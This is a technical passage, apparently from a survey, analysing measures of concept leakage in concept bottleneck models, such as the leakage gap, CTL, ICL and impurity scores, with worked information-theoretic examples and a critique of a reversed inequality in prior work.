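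When the concept is 1, the best predictor gives the top-right corner a probability of 0.8, and when it is 0, the predictor gives the bottom-left corner 0.8. The remaining entropy is −0.8 ln 0.8 − 0.2 ln 0.2 = 0.500 nats, so the gap is 0.693 − 0.500 = 0.193 nats. This is more than twice the gap in the 70% example, but it comes from the link between shape and position in the collection, not from an encoder error. Annotated shapes would provide just as much information about position.

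Marconato and colleagues remove such links by intervening on the excluded factors, which cuts them off from common causes such as biased data collection. The following procedure then generates the images and labels in Λ.

1. Draw the intended factors with their ordinary frequencies.
2. Draw the excluded factors separately, from a distribution π that the experimenter chooses.
3. Draw the label from p(y∣gₑₓ), which depends on the excluded factors only.
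4. Produce the image from all the factors together.

For the sprites, with π giving each corner the same probability, this changes the shares of the four combinations as follows.

| | Square, ordinary data | Other shape, ordinary data | Square, after intervention | Other shape, after intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-right | 40% | 10% | 25% | 25% |
| Bottom-left | 10% | 40% | 25% | 25% |

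Squares are now equally common in both corners, so the perfect concept provides no information about position and the gap falls from 0.193 nats to zero. An encoder that gave squares a slightly higher value in the top-right corner would still have a positive gap, because its output would vary with each sprite's position.

For a deterministic encoder, Λ equals I(M;Y) even in the ordinary data, without the intervention. But the intervention justifies calling this quantity leakage, because it leaves the encoder as the only way for information about position to reach the concepts.

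That conclusion holds only if forcing an excluded factor has no effect on the intended ones. Marconato and colleagues build this assumption into their formula, in which the intended factors keep their ordinary distribution after the intervention. The assumption fails when an excluded factor causes an intended one, as with the metal that changes color when heated. If temperature is excluded, a perfect color concept would predict a label based on temperature, and the gap would be positive without any leakage. To avoid this, the experimenter would have to set color and temperature independently, which is easy in a drawing but may be impossible with real metal.

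### The choice of interventions

Marconato and colleagues require only that the label vary under the distribution of interventions. If every intervention led to the same label, the entropy of Y would be zero and no concept could predict Y better than the uninformed predictor. The experimenter can otherwise choose any distribution, and the choice can greatly affect the value of Λ.

Two encoders with a concept for shape can leak in different parts of the image. Encoder A's output doesn't depend on position when the sprite is near the center, but near the edge it reveals which corner the sprite is closer to. Encoder B's output reveals the corner only near the center. If the two labels are equally common within each region, each encoder leaks ln 2 = 0.693 nats in the region where it reveals the corner and nothing in the other.

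| Share of sprites near the edge | Λ for encoder A | Λ for encoder B |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.069 | 0.624 |
| 50% | 0.347 | 0.347 |
| 90% | 0.624 | 0.069 |

The ranking of the two encoders reverses from one row to the next, even though neither encoder changes. An encoder's leakage depends on the label and on the distribution of interventions. Published values of Λ would therefore be hard to compare unless each came with a description of how the experimenter had set the excluded factors.

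The interventions also limit how large Λ can get, because they determine how often each label occurs. If they put 90% of the sprites near the top-right corner, the label has an entropy of only 0.325 nats, and the gap can't exceed that even for a concept that reveals the exact position. A sensible choice for π would be the distribution of positions likely to occur in use, or a uniform distribution if that is unknown.

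### Bounds for encoders with random outputs

The identity Λ = I(M;Y) can fail when the encoder is random. One possible encoder that Marconato and colleagues mention is a variational autoencoder, a network that turns each image into a probability distribution and draws its values from it. The hard concept models of Havasi and colleagues are another case, since they average the head's predictions for a 1 and a 0. For such encoders, Marconato and colleagues prove that

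I(M;Y) ≤ Λ ≤ I(Gₑₓ;Y)

so the gap is at least the information in the concept values and at most the information in the excluded factors themselves.

Both halves of the proof use Jensen's inequality, which for logarithms means that the log of an average is at least the average of the logs. For the probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, the log of the average is ln 0.5 = −0.693, while the average of the logs is −1.204.

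The lower bound follows from Jensen's inequality. To compute a predictor q's score in Λ, we average its predictions for an image over the drawn values m and then take the log. This score is at least as high as the one we would get by taking the log for each m and then averaging. The predictor p(y∣m), the true frequency of each label among cases with value m, scores −H(Y∣M) when the log is taken first, so it scores at least −H(Y∣M) in Λ, and so does the best predictor. Subtracting the uninformed score, −H(Y), gives Λ ≥ H(Y) − H(Y∣M) = I(M;Y). A deterministic encoder gives only one value to average for each image, so the inequality becomes an equality.

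For the upper bound, we group the images by their excluded factors, so that all sprites in the same position are in one group. Images within a group differ only in things that have no effect on the label, such as shape. We then apply Jensen's inequality again, this time to the average over the images in a group. It implies that giving every image in the group the same averaged forecast can't lower the average log-likelihood. This averaged forecast depends only on the excluded factors, so its score is at most −H(Y∣Gₑₓ), the score of the best predictor that sees those factors directly. The gap therefore can't exceed H(Y) − H(Y∣Gₑₓ) = I(Gₑₓ;Y).

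The upper bound also has a shorter derivation. For any encoder, q(y∣x) is a prediction made from the image, so Λ is at most I(X;Y), the information the image carries about the label. The image is connected to the label only through the excluded factors, so I(X;Y) is at most I(Gₑₓ;Y) by the data-processing inequality.

When the excluded factors determine the label, as position determines which corner is nearer, the upper bound is the entropy of the label. The bound is lower when the label is noisy. For example, if both corners are equally common and a random 10% of the sprites have the wrong corner recorded, the bound falls from 0.693 to 0.368 nats, because even the exact position no longer predicts the recorded label perfectly.

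### A case where the three quantities differ

Suppose the label is a fair bit that the excluded factors determine completely, so the upper bound is ln 2 = 0.693 nats. The encoder has one hard concept, which on each draw matches the label with probability 0.75 and takes the opposite value otherwise.

Someone who sees a single draw can be 75% confident that it matches the label. The remaining entropy is −0.75 ln 0.75 − 0.25 ln 0.25 = 0.562 nats, so I(M;Y) = 0.693 − 0.562 = 0.131 nats.

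Λ is larger because it scores the averaged prediction. Suppose the predictor gives a probability of 1 to whichever label matches the concept. For an image with label 1, it gives that label a probability of 1 on three quarters of the draws and 0 on the rest, so the averaged prediction is 0.75. The same holds for an image with label 0. The average log-likelihood is therefore ln 0.75 = −0.288, which no other predictor exceeds, and the gap is 0.693 − 0.288 = 0.405 nats.

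The table compares this predictor with a more cautious one, which gives the matching label a probability of 0.75.

| Probability for the matching label | Gain over the uninformed predictor on single draws | Gain after averaging over draws |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.131 | 0.223 |
| 1 | minus infinity | 0.405 |

A fully confident predictor does very badly on single draws, because one time in four it gives the correct label a probability of zero. Averaging removes this risk, since no averaged prediction is more extreme than 0.75.

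The extra information comes from the encoder's probabilities. For each image, the encoder produces a 1 with probability either 0.75 or 0.25, and this probability identifies the label with certainty, although a single draw does not. A head that received the probability itself, as with soft concepts, would reach the full 0.693 nats. Averaging over the draws recovers part of that.

For a random encoder, whether I(M;Y) or Λ is more relevant depends on how the model makes its predictions. If the head predicts from a single drawn value, I(M;Y) describes what the concept reveals about the label. If the model averages over draws, as the hard models of Havasi and colleagues do, Λ is the better description. A person who sees only a 1 or a 0 for each concept would then underestimate how much information the prediction can use.

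## What a zero gap shows and what it does not

If a model's concepts carry no information about the excluded factors, the leakage gap Λ is zero for every label that depends only on those factors. But a concept can have a gap of zero for one label and still reveal a lot about the excluded factors, so a gap of zero does not prove that the concepts are clean. Marconato and colleagues wrongly treat it as proof in *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder*.

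### Separation, disentanglement and alignment

The paper defines three properties of learned concepts, all in terms of what happens when someone intervenes on the generative factors.

Content-style separation means that the learned concepts don't change when only excluded factors change. ("Content" refers to the intended factors and "style" to the excluded ones.) If someone redraws a square at the same size in a different place, the values for shape and size should stay the same. For an encoder with random outputs, their distribution should stay the same:

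p(m ∣ do(gᵢₙ, gₑₓ)) = p(m ∣ do(gᵢₙ))

Marconato and colleagues measure violations of separation with a score called EMPIDA. For each setting of the intended factors, the score takes the largest distance between these two distributions over all settings of the excluded factors. It then averages these largest distances over the intended factors. Separation holds if the score is zero. The condition applies to the list of concepts as a whole and doesn't restrict how the list represents the intended factors.

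Disentanglement applies to each concept individually. For every concept Mⱼ, there must be one factor Gᵢ such that Mⱼ stays the same as long as Gᵢ does, whatever happens to the other factors:

maxⱼ minᵢ EMPIDA(Gᵢ, Mⱼ) = 0

The minimum selects the factor that best shields each concept from the others, and the maximum selects the concept with the worst result. The shielding factor has to be an intended one here, because otherwise a concept called "size" that recorded only position would count as disentangled.

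Alignment requires every learned concept to have the form

Mⱼ = μⱼ(Gᵢ, Nⱼ)

where Gᵢ is a single intended factor and Nⱼ is noise that is independent of everything else. There are two conditions. The first, D1, is that changing the other factors has no effect on Mⱼ, and that every intended factor has at least one concept. The second, D2, is that Mⱼ on average always rises or always falls as Gᵢ increases. A factor can have several concepts, as when a model represents temperature in both Celsius and Fahrenheit.

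D2 is needed because a person has to be able to name the concepts. If someone increases the size and sees one learned value rise steadily while the others stay constant, they can safely call that value "size".

According to the paper's Proposition 1, D1 is equivalent to disentanglement if the noise terms are independent. This claim is slightly too strong, because two concepts that both track shape are disentangled even though neither tracks size. Apart from this exception, alignment is disentanglement plus D2. The table compares four possible encoders for sprites that are either squares or ellipses and come in six sizes.

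| First learned value | Second learned value | Separated | Disentangled | Aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for a square, 0 for an ellipse | rises with size | yes | yes | yes |
| 1 for a square, 0 for an ellipse | a different value for each size, in scrambled order | yes | yes | no |
| shape plus size | shape minus size | yes | no | no |
| 1 for a square, 0 for an ellipse | size plus horizontal position | no | no | no |

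Alignment is the strongest property and separation the weakest.

### From alignment to a gap of zero

By Proposition 3, Λ is zero if the concepts satisfy content-style separation. Aligned concepts satisfy this condition, so they can't leak.

1. If the concepts are aligned, each one depends only on one intended factor and its own noise.
2. The distribution of the whole list then depends only on the intended factors, so p(m∣g) = p(m∣gᵢₙ). This is content-style separation.
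3. The experimenter sets the excluded factors independently of the intended ones, so the list of concepts is independent of the excluded factors.
4. The label depends only on the excluded factors, so the list is also independent of the label.
5. The best predictor that sees the list therefore can't do better than the label frequencies, and Λ = 0.

The third step relies on the intervention, which removes any link between shape and position in the original collection.

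For encoders with random outputs, the fifth step uses Jensen's inequality, as the proof of the upper bound on Λ does, to show that the averaged prediction can't score better than a single fixed forecast. So Λ ≤ 0, and since Λ can't be negative, it is zero.

The argument does not depend on D2, so a scrambled concept of size also has a gap of zero. It also does not depend on whether concepts are soft or hard. Marconato and colleagues therefore attribute leakage to a lack of separation, whereas Havasi and Lockhart and their colleagues attribute it to representing yes-or-no concepts with continuous values. The two explanations are compatible, since continuous values make it easier for an encoder to violate separation.

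In practice, the proposition is most useful for ruling out separation and alignment. If Λ is positive after a proper intervention, the concepts are not separated from the excluded factors and therefore not aligned.

### Testing some of the concepts

The proposition assumes that none of the concepts should predict the label. Corollary 1 extends it to models where one of them should. For example, a model might have concepts for a sprite's shape, size and position, and a label for whether the sprite is nearer the top-right or the bottom-left corner. Only the position concept should predict this label.

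The proof treats position as an excluded factor, like the claws in the earlier example, and leaves out its learned value. If the model is aligned, the remaining values depend only on shape and size, so their gap is zero by Proposition 3.

The experimenter has to remove every learned value that represents position. If the model has two copies of position and the experimenter removes only one, the other will still predict the corner, and the test will show leakage in a model that may be perfectly aligned.

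The same proof works if the label depends on several concepts, provided the experimenter removes all of them. But this can leave very little to test. If an arthritis grade depends on all ten clinical concepts in the x-ray data, removing them leaves nothing to test.

### The reversed inequality

After proving the bounds on Λ, Marconato and colleagues claim that the gap can be zero only if the concepts contain no information about the excluded factors. Their reason is that the data-processing inequality gives

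I(M;Y) ≥ I(M;Gₑₓ)

Both the September 2023 preprint and the journal version of that November give the inequality the wrong way around. If it were correct as printed, a gap of zero would force I(M;Gₑₓ) to be zero as well. The correction follows directly from the assumptions behind Λ and does not come from a later paper.

The label depends only on the excluded factors. Once those are known, the label provides no further information about the concepts, so the information in the concepts can be split into two parts:

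I(M;Gₑₓ) = I(M;Y) + I(M;Gₑₓ∣Y)

The last term can't be negative, so I(M;Y) ≤ I(M;Gₑₓ). The data-processing inequality gives the same result, because any connection between the concepts and the label passes through the excluded factors. The last term is the information the concepts carry about the excluded factors once the label is known, and the gap for that label can miss all of it.

A small example shows how badly the original claim can fail. The excluded factors are two independent fair bits, A and B. A is 1 if the sprite is in the top half of the image, and B is 1 if it is in the right half. The label is A. The learned value of the model's "is a square" concept is B, so it is 1 for every sprite on the right and 0 for every sprite on the left.

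Knowing whether a sprite is on the right doesn't help to predict whether it is at the top, so Λ = I(M;Y) = 0, and the concept passes the test perfectly even though it has nothing to do with squares. However, the concept carries one bit (0.693 nats) about the excluded factors, so the printed inequality would require 0 ≥ 0.693.

The corner label has the same weakness. If sprites are spread evenly over a square image, a concept called "size" might actually record how far each sprite lies toward the bottom-right rather than the top-left. At any value of this concept, as many sprites are nearer the top-right corner as are nearer the bottom-left one, so the gap is zero even though the concept measures only position.

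The error affects the paper's suggestion that leakage can serve as a proxy for content-style separation. A positive gap shows that separation fails, but a gap of zero doesn't show that it holds. The error doesn't affect the bounds on Λ, Proposition 3 or Corollary 1, because none of their proofs use the inequality.

### Testing more labels

The natural fix is to require a gap of zero for every label computable from the excluded factors. One such label has a separate value for each combination of those factors' values. Its gap is at least I(M;Gₑₓ), so if that gap is zero, the concepts carry no information about the excluded factors. In the example with A and B, this label has four values, and the concept's gap for it is 0.693 nats.

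Testing each factor separately can miss a leak. Suppose A and B are independent fair bits, and a concept is 1 exactly when they differ. The concept is independent of A and of B, so only a label that combines them reveals the leak. For two such bits, three yes-or-no labels are enough: A, B, and whether A and B differ. For ten, the corresponding list has 1,023 labels. A single label with 1,024 values would also work, but estimating its gap would require many images of each combination.

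A realistic test would include each excluded factor, a few combinations of those factors, and any label whose leakage would be especially harmful. A gap of zero rules out leakage about the label tested, but zero gaps on a short list of labels can't rule out leakage about other labels.

Even a gap of zero for every possible label would not fully establish content-style separation. Suppose half the sprites are squares, and the learned value for "is a square" is correct in the top half of the image and reversed in the bottom half. The value is then 1 for half the sprites in each part of the image, so by itself it gives no information about position. But moving a square from top to bottom changes the value from 1 to 0, which violates separation.

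Measuring concept accuracy would reveal the problem in this example, since the value is right only half the time. The problem can't occur if the learned concepts identify the intended factors perfectly, because a predictor could work out the true shape and use it to interpret the rest of the information. For less accurate concepts, the experimenter can repeat the test separately for squares and ellipses, or more generally for each setting of the intended factors.

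With drawn images, the experimenter can also test separation directly, without the labels, by moving the sprites. Marconato and colleagues suggest measuring D1 with the interventional robustness score, which estimates EMPIDA from data. They warn that the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of concepts, so a large model would require approximation.

### Concepts that leak only together

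An experimenter can also miss leakage by testing the concepts individually. Let the label Y be a fair bit, and let R be a fair bit independent of Y. The first learned concept is M₁ = R, and the second is M₂ = R xor Y, which is 1 if R and Y differ and 0 if they are the same. The four combinations of R and Y are equally likely.

| R | Y | M₁ | M₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
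| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

For each label, M₁ is 1 in one row, and so is M₂. Each concept alone therefore has a gap of zero. But the label is 1 exactly when M₁ and M₂ differ, so the pair has a gap of 0.693 nats, the largest possible for this label.

Comparing the two concepts with each other doesn't reveal the leakage, because they are independent. Parisini and colleagues proposed two leakage scores, one for the extra information a single concept carries about the label and one for the extra information two concepts carry about each other. *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses a version that sets negative values to zero, so both scores are zero for this pair whatever the annotated concepts are. Espinosa Zarlenga's definition also misses the pair, because it measures leakage about the label one concept at a time.

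*Measuring What Matters* (2026) averages the two scores over concepts and over pairs, and notes that both are zero for a model whose predicted concepts carry no information beyond the true values. The xor example shows that both can also be zero when the predicted concepts do carry extra information. Low scores can have other causes too. The same paper attributes one model's near-zero scores to the model predicting the label from the image rather than from its concepts.

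Removing the correlation between concepts does not reliably prevent leakage either. M₁ and M₂ are uncorrelated, and *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025) describes an early finding that jointly trained models leaked significantly even when their concepts were explicitly decorrelated.

The xor example also shows why Proposition 1 needs independent noise. If R is a random bit that the encoder generates for each image, the sprite's position affects neither the distribution of M₁ nor that of M₂. Each concept passes the EMPIDA test for disentanglement, although the two together reveal the label. Content-style separation fails because its definition applies to both values at once.

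A model with a linear head is unlikely to develop an exact xor, since no weighted sum of M₁ and M₂ separates the two labels. But a linear head can use a milder version, similar to the cats and dogs example from Havasi and colleagues. Suppose cats and dogs are equally common, and the value for "tail" is spread evenly between 0.90 and 0.98 for both. The value for "fur" is 0.001 higher than "tail" for every cat and 0.001 lower for every dog.

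| Concepts the predictor sees | Gap in nats |
|---|---|
| "tail" | 0 |
| "fur" | 0.017 |
| both | 0.693 |

"Fur" alone identifies the species only at the two ends of its range, which account for 2.5% of the images, but the difference between the "fur" and "tail" values identifies the species of every animal. In this case, comparing the concepts would raise suspicion, because "fur" is almost a copy of "tail".

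The definition of Λ avoids the problem by giving the predictor the whole list of concepts. The proof of Corollary 1 likewise covers all the remaining concepts together. Reporting a separate gap for each concept, or an average of those gaps, does not avoid the problem.

### Clean concepts that nobody can read

A concept can also pass every leakage test and still be useless to a person. The scrambled concept of size from the earlier table might have these values:

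| True size | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned value | 0.6 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

The concept's value depends only on size and identifies it exactly, so the concept is disentangled and every gap for an excluded label is zero. But a person who sees a value of 1.0 for "size" will assume that the sprite is as large as possible, when it is the third smallest. A concept whose value is always 0.5 also passes every leakage test, even though it carries no information.

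Some measures of disentanglement also fail to detect scrambled concepts. DCI, a common one, trains a model to predict the annotated concepts from the learned ones, then checks whether each learned concept is useful for predicting only one annotated concept. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* uses a nonlinear predictor for this, such as a random forest. A random forest can easily learn that 1.0 means size 3, so a scrambled concept can get a perfect score.

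Marconato and colleagues used a linear predictor instead in their earlier work on GlanceNets. The correlation between true size and learned value in the table is only 0.09, so a linear predictor would do very badly. A high linear score is evidence for both D1 and D2, but a low score doesn't prove that a concept is misaligned, because the true relationship could be a curve that always rises.

Marconato and colleagues later recommended measuring the two conditions separately. For D2, they suggest checking whether larger changes in a factor produce larger changes in the learned value, using a rank correlation between the two distances. This measure can also penalize an aligned concept. For example, if the learned value is the cube of the size, it changes by 26 when the size goes from 1 to 3, but by 91 when the size goes from 5 to 6. A simpler check for one ordered factor is the rank correlation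 between the factor and the average learned value. This correlation is 1 or −1 for any concept that satisfies D2.

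## Measuring leakage when concepts are meant to predict the label

The leakage gap Λ compares a predictor that uses the learned concepts with one that has no information. This comparison makes sense only if clean concepts would carry no information about the label, but in most concept-based models the concepts are meant to predict it. For example, "bone spurs" is one of the x-ray concepts because it helps to grade arthritis, so a predictor using a perfect version of it would do better than the uninformed predictor even with no leakage.

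The gap can't distinguish a concept that is meant to predict the label from a leaky one. Suppose half the sprites in a collection are squares, and the label is whether a sprite is a square. A perfect "is a square" concept has a gap of 1 bit, the most this label allows. If the concept also encodes each sprite's position, the gap is still 1 bit.

When every concept is relevant to the label, researchers can't test for leakage by leaving out the relevant ones. They have to compare what the learned concepts reveal about the label with what the annotated concepts reveal, rather than with a baseline of no information, as Margeloiu and colleagues did in their x-ray tests. Later papers turned this comparison into scores.

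### Subtracting the annotated information

The simplest approach is to measure the information in the learned concept and subtract the information in the annotated one. Parisini and colleagues do this for each concept separately and call the result the concepts-task leakage score, or CTL:

CTLᵢ = max(0, I(Mᵢ;Y)/H(Y) − I(Cᵢ;Y)/H(Y))

Here Mᵢ is the learned version of concept i and Cᵢ is the annotated version. Dividing by the entropy of the label turns both terms into shares of the total uncertainty, so the score lies between 0 and 1.

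For example, suppose the label is "cat" or "dog" and has an entropy of 1 bit. If the annotated concept "long whiskers" carries 0.12 bits about the label and the learned version carries 0.53, the score is 0.41. If the learned version carries only 0.05 bits, the difference is negative and the score is zero. Parisini and colleagues interpret a negative difference as a sign that the encoder has learned the concept badly, rather than as leakage.

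The score for a whole model is the average over its concepts, which can hide a single bad concept. If "long whiskers" is one of ten concepts and the other nine don't leak, the model's CTL is only 0.041. Parisini and colleagues therefore also report each concept's score, and they allow a weighted average when some concepts matter more than others.

CTL detects differences between models that accuracy does not. On three synthetic data sets, pairs of models had almost identical accuracy on both concepts and labels but responded differently to concept interventions. On one data set, both models had 100% concept and label accuracy. In every pair, the leakage scores differed clearly between the two models.

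For hard models, CTL was never significantly different from zero. Parisini and colleagues expected this. They consider hard models free of leakage by construction because the encoder learns without the label and the head receives only a 0 or a 1. But a hard concept can leak through the encoder's mistakes. Suppose an encoder calls every sprite in the top half of the image a square and classifies every sprite in the bottom half correctly. If squares make up 50% of the sprites in each half, the concept is right 75% of the time. It also carries 0.31 bits about which half the sprite is in, while the true shape carries none. If the label is which half the sprite is in, this concept has a CTL of 0.31.

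The subtraction also becomes unreliable when the learned concept is a long vector and the annotated one is a single yes-or-no value, because the bias in mutual information estimates depends on the number of dimensions. For these models, Parisini and colleagues drop the second term and report only I(Mᵢ;Y)/H(Y). This score doesn't account for how much the annotated concept itself reveals about the label, so a high value could come from a relevant concept that works as intended. The score is useful mainly for comparing models.

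### Conditioning on the annotated concepts

Another approach is to give the annotated concepts to both predictors. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, define leakage as the information that the learned concepts carry about the label once the annotated concepts are known:

I(M;Y∣C) = H(Y∣C) − H(Y∣M,C)

M and C are now the full lists of learned and annotated concepts. For an encoder without randomness, the same quantity can be written as a gap between two best predictors:

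I(M;Y∣C) = max over q of E[log q(y∣m,c)] − max over r of E[log r(y∣c)]

The only change from Λ is that both predictors also receive c. If the annotated concepts were the same for every image, they would help neither predictor, and the formula would reduce to Λ. Makonnen and colleagues estimate the two terms with two trained classifiers, and in synthetic tests their estimates generally fell as they built less leakage into the concepts.

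Random mistakes don't count as leakage under this definition. If an encoder gets "is a square" wrong for a random 10% of sprites, its output adds no information about the label once the true shape is known. Mistakes do count if they depend on something besides shape that predicts the label, such as the sprite's position.

### Three encoders for one concept

The two approaches can disagree completely. Let C be 1 if a sprite is a square, and let L be 1 if it is in the top half of the image. C and L are independent fair bits. The label Y is the pair (C, L), so it has four equally likely values and an entropy of 2 bits. The model has a single concept, "is a square", and the table compares three encoders for it.

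| What the encoder outputs as "is a square" | Uninformed gap, I(M;Y) | Difference, I(M;Y) − I(C;Y) | Conditional information, I(M;Y∣C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| the shape, M = C | 1 bit | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| the shape and the position, M = (C, L) | 2 bits | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| the position only, M = L | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |

An encoder that outputs the shape is perfect, yet it has an uninformed gap of 1 bit because shape is half of the label. Both annotated baselines correctly give it a score of zero. Their scores also match for the encoder that outputs both shape and position, which carries 1 bit more than it should.

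The measures give different results for the encoder that outputs only the position. Its concept is unrelated to squares, but it carries exactly as much information about the label as the true shape does, so the difference is zero. The conditional information is 1 bit, because someone who knows the shape still needs the position to work out the label.

The reason becomes clear if we write the information in M and C together in two ways. We can start with C and add what M contributes, or start with M and add what C contributes:

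I(C;Y) + I(M;Y∣C) = I(M;Y) + I(C;Y∣M)

Rearranging gives

I(M;Y) − I(C;Y) = I(M;Y∣C) − I(C;Y∣M)

The first term on the right is the information about the label that the encoder has added to the concept. The second is the information about the label that the true concept carries but the learned one has lost. Subtraction gives only the net change, so it misses leakage whenever the encoder loses as much as it adds. For example, the encoder that outputs position adds 1 bit and loses 1 bit, so the net change is zero.

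Measuring concept accuracy would reveal the problem with this encoder. Position matches shape for only half the sprites, so the concept is no more accurate than a coin toss. But a milder version of the problem can pass both checks. Suppose an encoder gets the shape right for 95% of sprites, with random errors, and the later digits of its output also indicate, with 80% accuracy, which half of the image the sprite is in.

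- The errors about shape lose 0.286 bits.
- The hint about position adds 0.278 bits.
- The difference is −0.008 bits, so CTL is zero.
- The conditional information is 0.278 bits.

A user would see an accurate concept and a leakage score of zero, even though the head could use the concept to guess the sprite's position with 80% accuracy. In practice, a loss of intended information is unlikely to cancel out the leakage exactly, but any such loss makes CTL too low. The score is therefore most reliable for encoders that preserve nearly everything the true concept reveals about the label.

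Conditional information is never smaller than the difference, and it can overstate what a model can use. For the earlier encoder that reverses "is a square" in the bottom half of the image, the conditional information about a position label is 1 bit, because the encoder's output reveals the position to someone who knows the true shape. But the head could use this information only if another learned concept revealed the shape.

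### Mistakes in the annotations

Both approaches assume that the annotations are correct. Suppose the label is whether a sprite is a square, the annotators get the shape wrong 10% of the time, and the encoder always gets it right. The annotated concept then carries 0.53 bits about the label, and the learned concept carries 1 bit. The difference and the conditional information are both 0.47 bits. Both scores therefore indicate substantial leakage in a perfect concept, because the encoder is more accurate than the annotations.

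The annotations can also be too coarse. If annotators record only whether a bone spur is present, an encoder that tracks its size will appear to leak whenever size helps predict the arthritis grade. This is leakage if the concept should mean "a bone spur is present", but not if it should mean "how large the bone spur is". The formulas cannot distinguish these cases because they use the annotations as the definition of the concept.

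### When the concepts already determine the label

Conditioning on the full list of annotated concepts can also miss leakage. The conditional information can't exceed H(Y∣C), the uncertainty about the label that remains once the annotated concepts are known. If those concepts determine the label, H(Y∣C) is zero, so the measure is zero for every encoder.

For example, we can give the sprite model a second concept, "is in the top half", whose annotated value is L. The label is still (C, L), so the annotated concepts now determine it. The encoder for the new concept is perfect, but the encoder for "is a square" still outputs both the shape and the position.

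| Measure | Value |
|---|---|
| Conditional information for the full list, I(M;Y∣C) | 0 bits |
| Conditional information for "is a square" given its own annotation | 1 bit |
| CTL for "is a square" | 0.5 |
| CTL averaged over both concepts | 0.25 |

When the list had one concept, Makonnen and colleagues' measure gave this encoder 1 bit of leakage. Adding a second concept reduces that to zero, even though the output for "is a square" hasn't changed. CTL still detects the problem because it compares each learned concept only with its own annotation.

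The bird data are close to this situation. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* describes the 112 annotated attributes as sufficient for inferring the species. If they are, the conditional information for the full list must be about zero for any model of these birds, no matter how badly its concepts mix up wings and legs.

Testing each concept against its own annotation avoids this blind spot but can miss information that concepts carry only in combination, as in the xor example. Testing the full list can detect that information but has the blind spot, so the two kinds of test are best used together.

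### Leakage from one concept to another

In the example with two concepts, the extra information in "is a square" is about the other concept. This kind of leakage can mislead a user even when it adds no information to the list as a whole. Parisini and colleagues give an example from cancer diagnosis. A tumor's grade describes how aggressive it looks under a microscope, and its stage describes how far the cancer has spread. The two are correlated but have separate clinical definitions, so a doctor reading a value for grade doesn't expect it to depend partly on the stage.

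Their interconcept leakage score, or ICL, measures how strongly two learned concepts depend on each other and subtracts how strongly the annotated ones do:

ICLᵢⱼ = max(0, I(Mᵢ;Mⱼ)/√(H(Mᵢ)H(Mⱼ)) − I(Cᵢ;Cⱼ)/√(H(Cᵢ)H(Cⱼ)))

The square roots scale the information by the entropies of the two concepts, so this score also lies between 0 and 1. A model's ICL is the average over all pairs of different concepts. If grade and stage are correlated in the patients, the second term accounts for this, and the score includes only the excess. For the two sprite concepts, the learned values share 1 bit and have entropies of 2 bits and 1 bit. The annotated values are independent, so the score is 1/√2, or about 0.71.

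Parisini and colleagues judge that one model leaks more than another if its CTL and ICL are both clearly higher, or if one is clearly higher and the other is about the same. If one score is clearly higher and the other clearly lower, their rule doesn't rank the models.

An older measure, the oracle impurity score (OIS), comes from work by Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues in 2023. In the form that Parisini and colleagues give, an experimenter trains small networks to predict each annotated concept from each learned one and records the AUC of every prediction in a table, π(M,C). The experimenter then makes a second table, π(C,C), by predicting the annotated concepts from one another. For k concepts, the score is

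OIS = (2/k) × ‖π(M,C) − π(C,C)‖

where the double bars mean squaring every difference, adding the squares and taking the square root. A score of 0 means that each learned concept predicts the others exactly as well as its annotated version does. The largest possible score is 1.

ICL compares learned concepts with each other, while OIS compares them with annotated concepts. The two measures can give opposite results. In the table, C₁ and C₂ are independent fair bits, B is a third bit that records whether the background is light or dark, and the small networks predict as well as possible.

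| Learned concepts | ICL | OIS |
|---|---|---|
| Both also record the background: M₁ = (C₁, B), M₂ = (C₂, B) | 0.5 | 0 |
| The two are swapped: M₁ = C₂, M₂ = C₁ | 0 | 1 |

Two concepts that both record the background depend on each other, but neither reveals anything about the other's annotated value. If the encoder swaps the two concepts, they are as independent as they should be but have each other's names. ICL also ignores cases where two learned concepts are less closely related than the annotated ones, whereas OIS penalizes a difference in either direction.

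OIS performed poorly in Parisini and colleagues' experiments. It was well above zero for hard models, and about as high as for soft models with considerable leakage. Mistakes in the hard concepts can't easily explain this, since the hard models predicted every label correctly on one data set. The score also varied a lot when they recalculated it for the same model, because each calculation trains new networks from random starting points.

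The same 2023 work introduced the niche impurity score (NIS), which tests whether a group of learned concepts can jointly predict an annotated concept outside the group. It could therefore detect information spread over several concepts, which tests of single pairs miss. A score of 0.5 means the group predicts no better than chance, and 1 means perfect prediction. Annotated concepts that are naturally correlated would also score above 0.5. Correlation can't be the only problem, however, because Parisini and colleagues found high scores for hard models even on data with independent concepts. In their comparison, the score tended to be lower for models with more leakage, and they concluded that it is unsuitable as a measure of leakage.

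### Two meanings of "concept leakage"

Researchers use "concept leakage" for two different problems. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* uses it for extra information that a concept carries about the label. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2025) uses it only for information that a concept carries about other concepts, and calls extra information about the label "task leakage".

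They define task leakage by the condition I(Y;X∣C) > 0, meaning that the image X contains information about the label Y beyond what the concepts C provide. In one example, they change an image so that the concepts "red" and "edible" stay the same but the object is no longer an apple. If C stands for the annotated concepts, the condition holds exactly when those concepts are incomplete as Havasi and colleagues define it.

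This condition describes the list of concepts, not the encoder. In the example with one concept and three encoders, I(Y;X∣C) is 1 bit in every case, because the image always shows the position and the list never includes it. That holds even for the encoder that outputs the shape and nothing else. The learned concepts come from the image, so by the data-processing inequality

I(M;Y∣C) ≤ I(X;Y∣C)

The image therefore sets an upper limit on this kind of leakage, and an encoder may use all, some or none of it.

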